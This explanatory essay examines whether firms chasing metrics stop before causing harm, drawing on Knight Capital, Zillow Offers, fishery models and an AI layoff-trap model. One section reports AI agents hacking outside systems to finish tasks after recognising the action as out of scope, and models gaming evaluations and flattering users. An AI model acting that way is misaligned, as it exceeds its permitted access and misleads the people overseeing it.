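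In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some traders got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones. The case is evidence that a large, regulated firm can be slow to stop even when it is losing its own money, since Knight took 45 minutes. It is not evidence that pursuing a metric does damage, because nobody at Knight wanted these trades.

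### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow runs property websites and is known for its automated estimates of house prices. In 2018, through a business called Zillow Offers, it began buying homes for cash to repair and resell. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts on 18 October, and on 2 November its board decided to close the business. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 records a write-down of $407.9 million on homes that it had "unintentionally" bought for too much. The segment that included Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million that year.

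Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company expected (Zillow Group, 2021). On this account, the software failed, and management noticed and stopped.

Investors who sued Zillow gave a different account, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (2022). They alleged that Zillow was falling behind its target of 5,000 homes a month. Under Project Ketchup, from about June to August 2021, it allegedly raised offers by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, paying well above the prices that its algorithm and pricing analysts indicated. The investors alleged that Zillow then cut what it paid for renovations to save money, contractors turned down the work, and unsold homes piled up. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) describes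 purchasing managers adding up to 7% to the algorithm's price, and purchases more than doubling in a single quarter.

No court has tested these claims, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027. They are compatible with Barton's explanation, since a firm can both forecast badly and overpay on purpose. But if they are true, people overrode the software's more cautious output.

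Zillow had its own stopping rule. In September 2021 an executive told investors that the company wanted its margin on each home to stay within 2 percentage points of break-even, and that the second-quarter margin had been 5.76 percent, largely because house prices were rising. Read literally, the rule gave Zillow a reason to offer sellers more when its margin was that high, so it may have encouraged higher bids shortly before the losses appeared.

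The board closed the business about five months after the alleged increases began. Zillow Group survived and reported $3.1 billion in cash and investments at the end of the year. About a quarter of its more than 6,400 employees were expected to lose their jobs because of the closure. If the investors are right, some contractors had already lost income, while homeowners who sold to Zillow at the higher prices did well.

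The program did not stop itself in time in any of these cases. An exchange's mechanism intervened after 13 minutes, technicians after 45 minutes and a board after about five months, and the wider market survived each time. This counts against premise 4, but only for harms that show up fairly soon as a price or a loss in somebody's accounts, as these three did. A slow loss of skill or trust might not show up that way.

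### Do more general models have better judgement?

A general model might seem safer to put in charge of a metric because it can interpret a written warning, which the programs at Knight and in the flash crash could not.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate, doubts that either can in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), a column in The Korea Times. Laboratories train their models by reinforcement learning to score well on measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark results. He thinks this explains why the models game evaluations, flatter users and give wrong answers with confidence. He also suspects that the damage accumulates, because laboratories keep readjusting one large model for each new task instead of building separate models for work such as coding and law, and every adjustment may distort how the model behaves elsewhere.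 He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and compares it to a car with an impressive engine but steering and brakes that don't work.

Acemoglu presents this as a hypothesis and writes that the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to know whether it is right. The individual faults he lists are easier to establish than the claim that training on one task causes faults in another. A laboratory could test that claim by training copies of the same model on different numbers of tasks and comparing how they behave on work that none of the tasks covered.

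The opposing case is that general models understand what people want much better than earlier systems did. The genetic algorithm in Krakovna's example, which produced a radio when its designers wanted an oscillator, had a score to optimise but no representation of their intentions. An engineer can tell a general model in one sentence that picking up a signal from nearby computers would not count. The engineer may not need to, because the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing what people usually mean by such a request. It can also respond to an ambiguous instruction with a question. If most over-optimisation came from misunderstanding, general models should do less of it.

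Better understanding doesn't guarantee that a model will stop, however. Acemoglu points to incidents in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside systems while pursuing their assigned tasks. He quotes a reasoning log in which an agent described one such action as "outside intended scope" but concluded that the agents should continue, because the task was impossible otherwise and other agents were doing the same. The agent appears to have identified the limit correctly and gone past it. One line from one log is weak evidence, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what drives its behaviour. But Anthropic's own analysis of its breaches, as quoted by Acemoglu, supports this interpretation, referring to "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

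If that is the usual pattern, general models change the problem more than they remove it. A firm could ask the model itself whether to stop, and could also have its plans reviewed by a second model that isn't rewarded for improving the metric. This is an advantage over the systems in the three cases, but it only helps firms that want to know whether they should stop.

Contrary to the collapse argument, Acemoglu's remedy is simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined fields. He argues that a model optimised and used only for legal work shouldn't create broader problems. Confining a legal model this way may well keep it from hacking anyone, but a narrow task can have wide effects. The selling program of 2010 did one thing in one market by a simple rule, and share prices across the country fell while it ran. A tool that did nothing except draft lawsuits cheaply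 could overwhelm the courts if every law firm used it.

### Why managers override a sound rule

A firm can have a good stopping rule and still ignore it, because the people who can switch the system off may gain from keeping it running, most obviously through their pay. Suppose a purchasing manager gets a $200,000 bonus for buying a certain number of homes this quarter. Continuing to buy has an 80% chance of earning the firm $10 million and a 20% chance of losing it $100 million. On average the firm loses $12 million (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12), so it should stop. But the manager gets her bonus only if she continues. She may sincerely believe that the firm should buy for one more quarter, particularly since doing so has an 80% chance of making money.

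Firms can correct some of this by paying the bonus only after the homes have sold. But employees put less value on pay that is delayed and uncertain, and a competitor that pays immediately can hire them away.

Competition also directly discourages firms from stopping. A firm that stops while its rivals carry on may lose customers and investors to them, and if the harm falls on everyone, stopping alone does little to prevent it. Zillow's investors allege that competitive pressure affected its decisions, and that it raised its offers to catch up with competitors such as Opendoor and Offerpad, which had entered the business earlier.

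Zillow's competitors Opendoor and Offerpad began to pull back from purchases during the summer of 2021 because they were wary of predicting the market, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Bisnow cites. So rivals do sometimes stop, and on the investors' account Zillow sped up as the pressure to keep pace was easing. Opendoor and Offerpad had a strong reason to be careful, because a firm that overpays for a house has to sell that house itself.

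## If a firm depends on people, why would falling results not stop it?

The best objection to the collapse argument applies Opendoor and Offerpad's reason for caution to everything a firm needs from people. A call centre that wears out its staff loses experienced workers. Their replacements take longer over each ticket, which raises the cost per ticket that the firm wants to lower. The scheduling software can respond without any concept of exhaustion, because rosters that drive people away now score badly. If the software and the managers both miss the rise in cost, the firm loses business to competitors that noticed. On this view, firms that depend more on people stop harming them sooner, because the harm worsens the firm's own metric.

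Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) consider a version of this objection in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, in which users abandon harmful AI systems, regulators reject them and better ones replace them. They reply that such selection works only under certain conditions, including that it acts before the damage accumulates. They argue this in a position paper and do not measure it. Economists have studied the same question for fish and forests, using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

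### A stock that renews itself

Suppose a lake can hold at most 100 units of fish, and a stock of S units grows by 0.2S(1 − S/100) units a year. A small stock grows by nearly 20% a year, but this adds few fish. A stock close to 100 also adds few, because the lake is crowded. Growth is greatest at S = 50, where it is 0.2 × 50 × 0.5 = 5 units a year, so nobody can take more than 5 units a year indefinitely. Copeland and Taylor (2009), in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, use this equation for renewable resources in general, including forests and aquifers.

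A region's pool of trained nurses is loosely similar to the lake, though the numbers here apply only to the lake. Experienced nurses teach beginners, so a region with few nurses left can train only a few more. When the pool is full, there are few vacancies for new nurses.

One group of users takes 6% of the stock each year. In the first year that is about 6 units, more than the lake can replace, so the stock and the catch both shrink. The decline ends when growth matches the catch, at 0.2(1 − S/100) = 0.06, or S = 70. From then on the users take 4.2 units a year.

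A second group takes a fixed 6 units a year, whatever the stock.

| Year | Stock, taking 6% | Yearly catch, taking 6% | Stock, taking 6 units | Yearly catch, taking 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.0 | 100 | 6 |
| 10 | 76 | 4.5 | 69 | 6 |
| 20 | 71 | 4.3 | 56 | 6 |
| 30 | 70 | 4.2 | 46 | 6 |
| 40 | 70 | 4.2 | 33 | 6 |
| 50 | 70 | 4.2 | 8 | 6 |

The second group's stock runs out after about 51 years. Until then, the fixed target keeps its catch level even as the stock declines, so anyone judging the two groups by their catch would prefer the second one every year. Even a count of the fish could mislead, because the loss slows from 6 units a year at the start to 1 unit a year around year 26, as if the stock were stabilising. The loss then speeds up again, and the last 30 units disappear in about nine years.

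The second group could sustain a fixed target if it were lower. If they took 4 units a year, the stock would settle at about 72. Taking a percentage can also eventually empty the lake if it is 20% or more each year. The first group's rule works because 6% is low enough and because the users accept a smaller catch. If they responded to each bad year by fishing longer to get back to 6 units, they would be doing what the second group does. A call centre does much the same when it covers for departing staff with overtime to keep closing 5,000 tickets a day.

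### Rising costs as a warning

The second group does get one warning, because its work gets harder as the stock shrinks. In Copeland and Taylor's model, the catch from an hour's work is proportional to the stock. Catching six units therefore takes twice as many hours in a half-full lake as in a full one, and ten times as many when only 10 units are left. A firm that tracked profit would notice the extra hours long before a firm that tracked only its catch.

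Evidence from real fisheries supports this. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, studied four fisheries and found that the stock that brings the largest profit over time is bigger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch, mainly because plentiful fish are cheaper to catch. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) reports that once stocks reached their target size, the same or a slightly smaller catch took 20 to 30% less effort. In these fisheries, profits would turn negative long before the fish ran out.

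This warning appears only if scarcity raises costs, and sometimes it doesn't. Some small fish gather in dense schools, so a boat that finds a school can fill its nets about as cheaply when few fish are left. Readers' trust may be more like these fish than the ones in the lake. A misleading headline may be as likely to get a click from a reader who is about to give up on the site as from a loyal one.

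Better technology can also offset the rise in costs. Copeland and Taylor compare a society's capacity to harvest with the resource's rate of growth. If new equipment makes the first group's crew 3.5 times as productive and they keep working the same hours, they take 21% of the stock each year, up from 6%, which is more than the lake can ever replace. AI that makes each hour of persuasion or recruitment more productive could have a similar effect on the people being persuaded or recruited.

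### Delay

Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can update an AI system in days, while people and institutions take weeks to years to learn new skills or change laws. A firm may therefore change its system many times before the effects of the first version appear.

They illustrate the problem with two imagined cases. In one, AI becomes standard in radiology. Junior doctors learn from scans that the AI has already annotated, senior doctors lose practice, and both become worse at catching the errors the AI misses. A measure of what doctors and AI achieve together would not show this decline in skill. In the other, competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty.

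Trivedi and colleagues use the restaurant and radiology examples to show how systems that each do their job can fail collectively, but the restaurant's problem would be easier to correct. Its owner can see the empty tables that evening and start asking for deposits. A hospital might discover that it lacks skilled radiologists only when the AI fails, years after the doctors who could have trained new ones have retired. The restaurant example is therefore weak support for the collapse argument, and the radiology example is much stronger, provided that something like it actually happens.

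Delay also makes a loss look smaller in a firm's calculations. At an interest rate of 10%, a loss of $1 million ten years from now counts as about $386,000 today, and one 20 years from now as about $149,000.

### A short horizon

In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* and a companion article in *Science*, both from 1973, the mathematician Colin Clark argued that even a single owner, who bears all the losses from depletion, "might actually prefer extermination to conservation", as the University of Washington quotes him. Many economists had blamed overfishing on competition between users.

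He treats every fish left in the water as an investment. Suppose one person owns a lake with 100 units of fish, can sell them for $1 million a unit, and pays nothing to catch them. Her other investments return 8% a year. She does best to sell 70 units now and keep 30, which yield 4.2 units a year indefinitely. That plan is worth $122.5 million today, compared with $100 million for selling everything.

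Now suppose the species grows slowly, with 0.05 in place of 0.2 in the equation. The stock then never grows by as much as 5% a year, so money in her other investments always grows faster than fish in the lake. She makes the most money by selling every fish, and she does so without making a mistake or missing a warning. Clark's own example of a slow-growing species was the blue whale.

Researchers dispute how often this happens. It happens only if catching the last fish is profitable, and Grafton and colleagues found that it would not be in the four fisheries they studied. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, had made a similar objection to another model, in which letting a slow-growing species go extinct could be best for society. He showed that this result depended on special assumptions about harvesting. Clark and his co-authors replied to Grafton's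 group in 2010. According to *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, they showed that extinction could still pay in Grafton's model, given certain prices, costs and interest rates, unless the catch responds strongly enough to effort and abundance. Grafton's estimates for one of the four fisheries fall just inside the range where extinction could pay.

The size of the stock matters too. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied cases where the benefit isn't proportional to the catch, for example because a large catch lowers the price. They found that an owner whose interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential should exhaust the stock only if it is already small.

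Clark's result may apply more often to managers than to owners. In Copeland and Taylor's model, people who are more likely to die each year discount the future more heavily, because they may not be there to benefit. The same calculation applies to a manager who may change jobs. A firm that discounts the future at 5% a year would keep 37.5 units in the lake. If its manager also has a 20% chance of leaving each year, and her pay depends only on sales while she is there, she in effect discounts at 25%. The fish can never grow that fast, so her best plan is to sell them all.

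### Many users

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin popularised the phrase "tragedy of the commons" with the example of a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the cost of overgrazing. Copeland and Taylor credit the economist H. Scott Gordon with the first complete analysis of the problem, published in 1954.

Suppose 20 hospitals hire from the same pool of nurses. One hospital saves $10,000 a year by cutting its training programme. The cut costs the 20 hospitals $50,000 a year in total in unfilled posts and agency fees, or $2,500 each, so the hospital that made it gains $7,500. But if all 20 make the same cut, each saves $10,000 and loses $50,000.

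Every hospital can then see that its results have fallen, and may know exactly why. But it still has no reason to restore its own programme, which would cost $10,000 and bring back only $2,500. So for the self-correction objection to hold, a firm's metric must fall and the firm must also get enough of the benefit from changing course. If the region had four hospitals, each would bear $12,500 of the damage from its own cut, so cutting would lose money. Firms are therefore more likely to correct damage to a shared resource where a few large ones dominate than where there are hundreds of small ones.

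### Thresholds

As long as any fish remain in the lake, the stock can recover. If the second group stopped in year 50, with 8 units left, the stock would be back at 70 about 17 years later. Real populations can recover more slowly. Newfoundland's cod stayed scarce for decades after the fishery closed in 1992.

*Open Access and Extinction* (Berck, 1979) shows that, where anyone may harvest, extinction depends on whether the smallest population that can survive is larger than the smallest population that is profitable to harvest. Suppose a species needs 20 units to survive, and boats cover their costs until only 15 are left. The boats are still making money when the population falls below 20, so the losses that would have stopped them come too late. If the species needed only 10 units, the boats would leave in time.

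Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* shows that when a species has a minimum viable population, even a patient sole owner does best to exhaust the stock if it starts small enough, whatever the interest rate.

A fixed target can also create a threshold for collapse that the stock doesn't have naturally, so a quota that has worked for 30 years can fail after one bad season. For example, a yearly catch of 4 units is sustainable in a full lake, but if disease reduces the stock below about 28 units, growth falls below 4 and the stock declines toward zero unless the users cut their catch.

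Berck's comparison is a good test for premises 4 and 5. Applying it means checking, for each human input, whether harming that input becomes unprofitable before the loss becomes permanent.

### How users govern a commons

Real users of a shared resource can often change the rules, unlike Hardin's herders. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades documenting how they do it. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and found enough detail to compare 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had informal rules about who could fish where and how. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems themselves, and 18 of those performed well. In a later comparison of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those run by farmers generally did better than those run by the government.

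Her laboratory experiments help explain why. Eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose returns fell as they used it more. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource. Game theory predicted 64, and players who could not communicate put in even more. When players could talk face to face, they often agreed on a lower total and mostly kept to it. Groups that also chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum after paying the fines.

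In the long-lasting cases, Ostrom found no single rule that always worked, but she did find common conditions:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more pay more.
- Most of the people affected can help change the rules.
- Monitors who answer to the users, or are users themselves, check both the resource and how much people take.
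- Penalties start small and grow with repeated violations.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises their right to make rules.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several layers.

In a review of more than 100 studies, about two-thirds supported the pattern that lasting arrangements met most of the conditions and failed ones didn't. Ostrom also stressed that many groups had tried and failed.

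Copeland and Taylor model similar ideas with a government that limits harvesting and takes away the harvesting rights of users it catches cheating. A higher price for the harvest makes those rights more valuable, so users have more to lose by cheating and protection can improve. But in what they call "Hardin economies", which combine many short-lived users, slow-growing resources and weak penalties, the resource stays unprotected at any price. Scarcity can therefore encourage better management, but only where enforcement is already strong enough.

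The 20 hospitals meet many of Ostrom's conditions. They know each other, they can count each other's trainees, and they could agree that hospitals that train too few nurses must pay into a common fund. Websites that compete for readers' trust are in a much worse position. New ones can appear at any time, no group of publishers can keep others out, and there is no agreed way to measure trust. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree on, particularly about wages and hiring.

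### Comparing the human inputs

The table below applies these conditions to five human inputs. Its ratings are rough judgements, not research findings. Knowledge looks the least protected, because the damage is slow, hard to see and widely shared. The damage from lost wages shows up much sooner, but mostly in other firms' sales. How well attention and trust are protected depends heavily on whether people can tell which firm harmed them and leave it.

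| Human input | How fast the damage returns | How visible it is | To whom it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages (as spending) | Months | High in total sales, low for any one firm's contribution | Mostly other firms |
| Knowledge | Years to decades | Low while existing answers still work | Everyone who uses it, including AI developers |
| Skill | Years, about as long as training takes | Low while AI keeps output level | The firm and others that hire from the same pool |
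| Attention | Weeks to years | Mixed, since usage can rise while users grow unhappier | Users first, then the platform if they can leave |
| Trust | Slowly, then suddenly | Low until a scandal or a mass departure | The firm if people can identify it, otherwise its whole industry |

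## Can firms automate away the wages that pay for their products?

A hospital that cut its training programme bore only a twentieth of the damage, because 19 others hired from the same pool of nurses. A firm that replaces workers with AI may be in a similar position. It keeps everything it saves on wages, but most of the spending its former workers give up would have gone to other firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) modelled whether firms that foresee this loss of spending would hold back, and concluded that a monopolist would but competing firms would not.

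Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes and AI* traces this worry to Karl Marx, who thought competition forces firms to undermine the system they depend on, and to John Maynard Keynes, who saw that the wages one business pays are the income of another's customers. The model can be used to calculate how far competing firms overshoot when they automate.

### One firm's decision

Imagine N identical firms that sell the same product. Each firm hands a share α of its tasks to AI and lays off the same share of its workers. Its choice depends on these quantities:

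- *w* is the wage for one task, and *c* is what AI costs for the same task.
- *s* = w − c is the saving from automating the task.
- *k* measures how hard AI is to integrate. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and once they have automated a share α, integrating the next task costs kα.
- *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend on this product.
- *η* is the share of lost wages that laid-off workers get back, through new jobs, benefits or other sources.
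- *ℓ* = λ(1 − η)w is the amount of sales that all the firms together lose for each automated task.

When w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1, automating a task saves 0.7. The worker who did it loses 1 in wages and gets back 0.3, so she has 0.7 less to spend. She would have spent half of that on this product, so ℓ = 0.35.

All the firms charge the market price and sell the same quantity, so they share the lost sales equally. If there are ten firms, the one that automated the task loses 0.035 and its nine rivals together lose 0.315. The firm keeps automating until integrating the next task would cost 0.7 − 0.035 = 0.665, which it reaches at 66.5% of its tasks. In general, it automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of 0.35 and stop at (s − ℓ)/k, or 35%.

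The first formula does not depend on what rivals do. A firm does best at 66.5% whether it expects its rivals to automate heavily or not at all, so better forecasts would not change its decision. Firms automate more when they have more competitors. A monopolist stops at 35%, two firms at 52.5% and a very large number of firms at 70%. Tsoukalas said in a statement quoted by HRD's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?* that each firm feels only "a tiny pinch" from its own layoffs.

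| | Tasks automated | Change in profit per job | Workers' income per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Firms decide together | 35% | +0.061 | 0.76 |
| Ten competing firms | 66.5% | +0.012 | 0.53 |
| Very many competing firms | 70% | 0 | 0.51 |

The profit column is sα − ℓα − kα²/2, where the last term is the total cost of integration. With ten firms, competition costs the owners about four-fifths of their potential gain. With very many firms, each lays off 70% of its workers, pays for the AI, and earns the same profit as before. The gain is exactly zero only because of the numbers used here. If AI cost 0.4 per task, profits would end up lower than before anyone automated.

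### A loss, but not a collapse

In the worst row of the table, workers lose about half their income, which would be a social disaster if it happened across an economy. The firms' sales fall by a quarter at most. Workers spend only half their wages on the product, so before AI arrived the firms needed at least 0.5 per job from other buyers just to cover wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this spending by other buyers *autonomous demand* and keep it fixed. Sales therefore started at 1 per job or more, and at 70% automation they fall by 0.245.

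The quantity of goods doesn't fall, because in the basic model AI does each task exactly as well as a worker. The price drops until everything sells, so no firm is left with unsold goods like the bottles in Wiener's example. In their introduction, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a limit of "boundless productivity and zero demand", but that cannot happen in their basic model, because output is fixed and the other buyers never leave the market.

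The model also contains no downward spiral, because firms decide only once how much to automate, and that amount doesn't depend on the level of demand. Weak sales therefore don't lead to another round of layoffs. The Truth International's *AI study warns mass automation could trigger global economic collapse* nevertheless presents the result as a cycle in which firms may keep automating as demand keeps falling. Such a spiral may be possible, but showing it would require a model with more than one period.

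### When AI is cheap and easy to install

Without integration costs (k = 0), a firm automates everything if the saving on each task exceeds the firm's own share of the lost sales. This leaves the owners as a group worse off only if the saving is smaller than the whole industry's loss. With the numbers above, automating a task saves 0.7 and costs the industry 0.35, so the owners would also choose full automation if they decided together, and there is no gap between the two outcomes.

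Now suppose AI costs 0.8 per task. A firm in a group of ten saves only 0.2 by automating a task, but it still gains because it bears just 0.035 of the 0.35 loss. When all ten automate, each saves 0.2 per task and loses 0.35. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by automating whatever the others do, but all are worse off when they all automate. With these values of λ and η, it occurs only if AI costs more than 65% of the wage.

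So in this version, mediocre AI creates the trap for owners, and cheap AI removes it. Something similar happens when integration costs are low but not zero. With c back at 0.3 and k at 0.3, both formulas give more than 100%, so firms automate everything whether they compete or act by agreement. Profits rise by 0.20 per job, while workers lose 70% of their income.

The collapse argument requires the damage to hurt the firms' own results. In the worst case for workers, this effect is too weak for the owners to regret automating. The owners then have no shared interest in stopping, and the remaining conflict is over who gets the income. According to a review by Suan Dusit University (2026), a version of the paper dated June 2026 considers the extreme of this case, in which wages disappear permanently. A tax on automation then has no purpose, because firms don't want to automate more than is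 best for society, and households depend on a basic income funded from profits.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also write that "better" AI, meaning AI that produces more per task, makes the excess worse. Each firm then expects to take customers from its rivals by automating further, but all of them expand equally and none gains market share. Cheaper AI, by contrast, raises the competitive rate and the best rate by the same amount, until one of them reaches 100%.

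### Why the gap does not close by itself

Economists usually expect wages to correct this imbalance. Layoffs leave more people looking for work, wages fall, and automating becomes less attractive. Suppose the wage settles at 0.6. The saving is then 0.3 and ℓ is 0.21, so ten firms automate about 28% of their tasks, although 9% would be best for them collectively. The gap shrinks from 31.5 points to about 19. If the wage fell to 0.3, automation would stop completely, but only because workers would cost no more than the machines. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this resolution "Pyrrhic".

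Free entry doesn't solve the problem either. Low profits drive some firms out, but those that stay still bear only their own share of the lost sales. The one exception occurs when integration costs nothing and one more competitor would lead every firm to automate, leaving profits too low to repay the cost of entry. That competitor then stays out, and no firm automates.

The firms could agree to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and none can easily check how much its rivals have automated. If nine of the ten firms kept to an agreement, they would each automate 38.5%, close to the best rate, while the tenth would still automate 66.5% and benefit from their restraint.

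A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, helps people but doesn't change a firm's decision to automate the next task, because it adds the same amount to sales either way. It may even attract new firms, in which case each firm would bear a smaller share of the losses and the gap would widen. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either. If the state takes 30% of profits, the choice that earned the most before tax still earns the most after it.

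In Forward Future's *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs*, a campaigner for basic income accepts the paper's central idea but disputes its conclusion about basic income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are more careful in the paper than in its abstract. They limit the result to an equal payment and say it does not cover every design. A payment only to people who lose their jobs would raise η and directly reduce the lost sales, as would retraining if it works. Raising η from 0.3 to 0.7 would cut the gap from 31.5 points to 13.5, and at η = 1 it would close. Giving workers a share of profits does less. Even if the ten firms handed over all their profits, they would still automate 63.6% of tasks.

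### A tax on each automated task

The remedy in the paper is a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges someone for the harm their action does to others. A firm already bears ℓ/N of the loss it causes, so the tax covers the rest, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With ten firms, that comes to 0.315 per automated task, nearly a third of a worker's wage. The firm now stops automating when integrating the next task would cost 0.7 − 0.035 − 0.315 = 0.35, which is where the firms would have stopped if they had decided together.

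Owners might still oppose the tax. It collects 0.110 per job, more than the 0.061 that automation earns them at the best rate. They end up worse off than with no tax unless the government returns the money. If it returns the money to them, they gain, but the workers who lost their jobs get none of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the money on those workers, and they expect successful retraining to gradually reduce the tax needed.

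A tax on automation would also be difficult to collect. Tax Research UK's *AI automation will not be our salvation* (2026) accepts the diagnosis, but the discussion below it questions whether anyone could calculate a tax on the people a company has not employed. Payroll records would show that a firm had laid off 100 clerks, but not how many clerks a new firm would have hired if it had not used AI from the start. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest mandatory reporting and audits of payrolls and purchases, and acknowledge that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

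The abstract of the March 2026 version states that "Only a Pigouvian automation tax can" correct the problem. A later abstract, which Unpopular Front reproduces, omits the word "only". The change makes sense, because a subsidy of 0.315 for every task that a person still does would give firms the same incentive as the tax. A firm that automated a task would lose the subsidy, just as it would incur the tax. But the subsidy costs the government about a fifth of the original wage bill, while the tax raises money.

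### Where the money goes

The basic model leaves out a good deal of spending. In it, owners spend none of their profits on the product, and none of the 0.3 that a firm pays for AI on each task is spent on the product either. In reality, some of that 0.3 becomes the wages of engineers, electricians and data-centre builders. If the people who received the 0.3 spent half of it on the product, as workers do with their wages, the lost sales per task would fall from 0.35 to 0.20. Ten firms would then automate 68% of tasks when 50% would be best, a gap more than two-fifths smaller than in the basic model.

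If owners spent half their profits on the product, the firms would automate 63.6%, the same as if workers received all the profits and spent half of them. So relaxing these assumptions weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

The model also measures losses in money, even though the price of the product falls. With very many firms, workers spend 49% less on it. If sales started at exactly 1 per job, the price falls by about a quarter, so the quantity workers can buy falls by 32%. The other buyers get about a third more goods for the same money, but the model doesn't count their gain because it covers only owners and workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that when AI raises output, measures in money understate what people gain from cheaper goods. Cheaper goods are of limited help to a laid-off worker with a mortgage, though, because the repayments don't fall with prices.

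The model also simplifies by covering only one industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this makes the problem look smaller than it is, since a laid-off accountant buys less from every industry. That is true, but a count of spending across the whole economy also has to include what the owners and AI suppliers spend in other industries.

Several economists and investors have addressed this wider count in published replies to an essay from Citrini Research. The essay, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite as an example of the public debate, described layoffs and falling spending as a loop with "no natural brake". In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht answers that prices are the brake, because when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. He adds that total output cannot rise while every kind of spending falls, because the two have to match.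 According to Finviz, Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research argued similarly that production generates income for someone, who is likely to spend it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the investment firm Citadel had argued that the essay's scenario requires wages to collapse and profits to go entirely unspent.

These replies are stronger against the idea of an endless spiral than against the layoff trap. In the trap, prices already fall and all the goods sell, yet firms still earn less than they could have. MacDonell's argument is weakest where it relies on the word "likely". If income moves from people who spend nearly all of it to people who save much of it, total spending can fall for as long as nobody borrows and invests the extra savings.

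### What a central bank could do

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a working paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, studies this case. It models a whole economy in which workers spend everything they earn and capitalists like to accumulate wealth. Firms can use capital for some tasks, and advances in AI increase the share of tasks for which they can do so. Labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that firms have not automated, so if firms automate 40% of tasks, workers receive 60% of output.

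A simplified calculation shows how a slump begins. Suppose output is 100, workers earn and spend 60, and capitalists spend the other 40 on consumption and investment. AI then raises the automated share to 50%. If capitalists still spend 40, that is now half of all spending, so output drops to 80 and workers earn 40. Workers lose a third of their income because they receive a smaller share of a smaller output. The economy could produce more than before, but firms cannot sell that much. In the full model, weak sales also discourage investment, which deepens the slump.

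A central bank can prevent this by cutting interest rates enough to keep everyone employed. In the same calculation, if cheaper borrowing raised capitalists' spending to 60, output would be 120 and workers would earn 60 again. Fornaro and Wolf find that when the central bank does this, the economy booms, with investment rising first. In the medium run, workers consume more than before because output grows enough to more than offset their smaller share of it.

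Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles to full employment. At first, firms need fewer workers, so full employment requires lower real wages. Money wages adjust slowly, so most of the change has to come from rising prices, which a central bank is supposed to prevent. Later, weak consumption by workers may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, which is lower than the central bank can go. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which make workers cheaper for firms and support workers' incomes. They do not predict a slump or consider it the most likely outcome.

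Their model suggests that lost spending is easier to repair than an emptied lake. A government can send out payments within weeks, and customers can then start buying again. That counts against premise 5, which requires damage that nobody can undo. But the damage can last for people who lose their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research that found large, persistent losses of earnings after earlier layoffs. A government may also refuse to repair damage that it could repair, and neither model covers that political failure.

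### What the data showed by late 2026

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas open with the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The economist Claudia Sahm disagreed in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026), arguing that Block is not representative of tens of millions of American businesses.

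Wider data support her so far. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares American occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed fifth. Job advertisements for software developers, one of the most exposed occupations, had grown faster than those for other occupations over the previous year.

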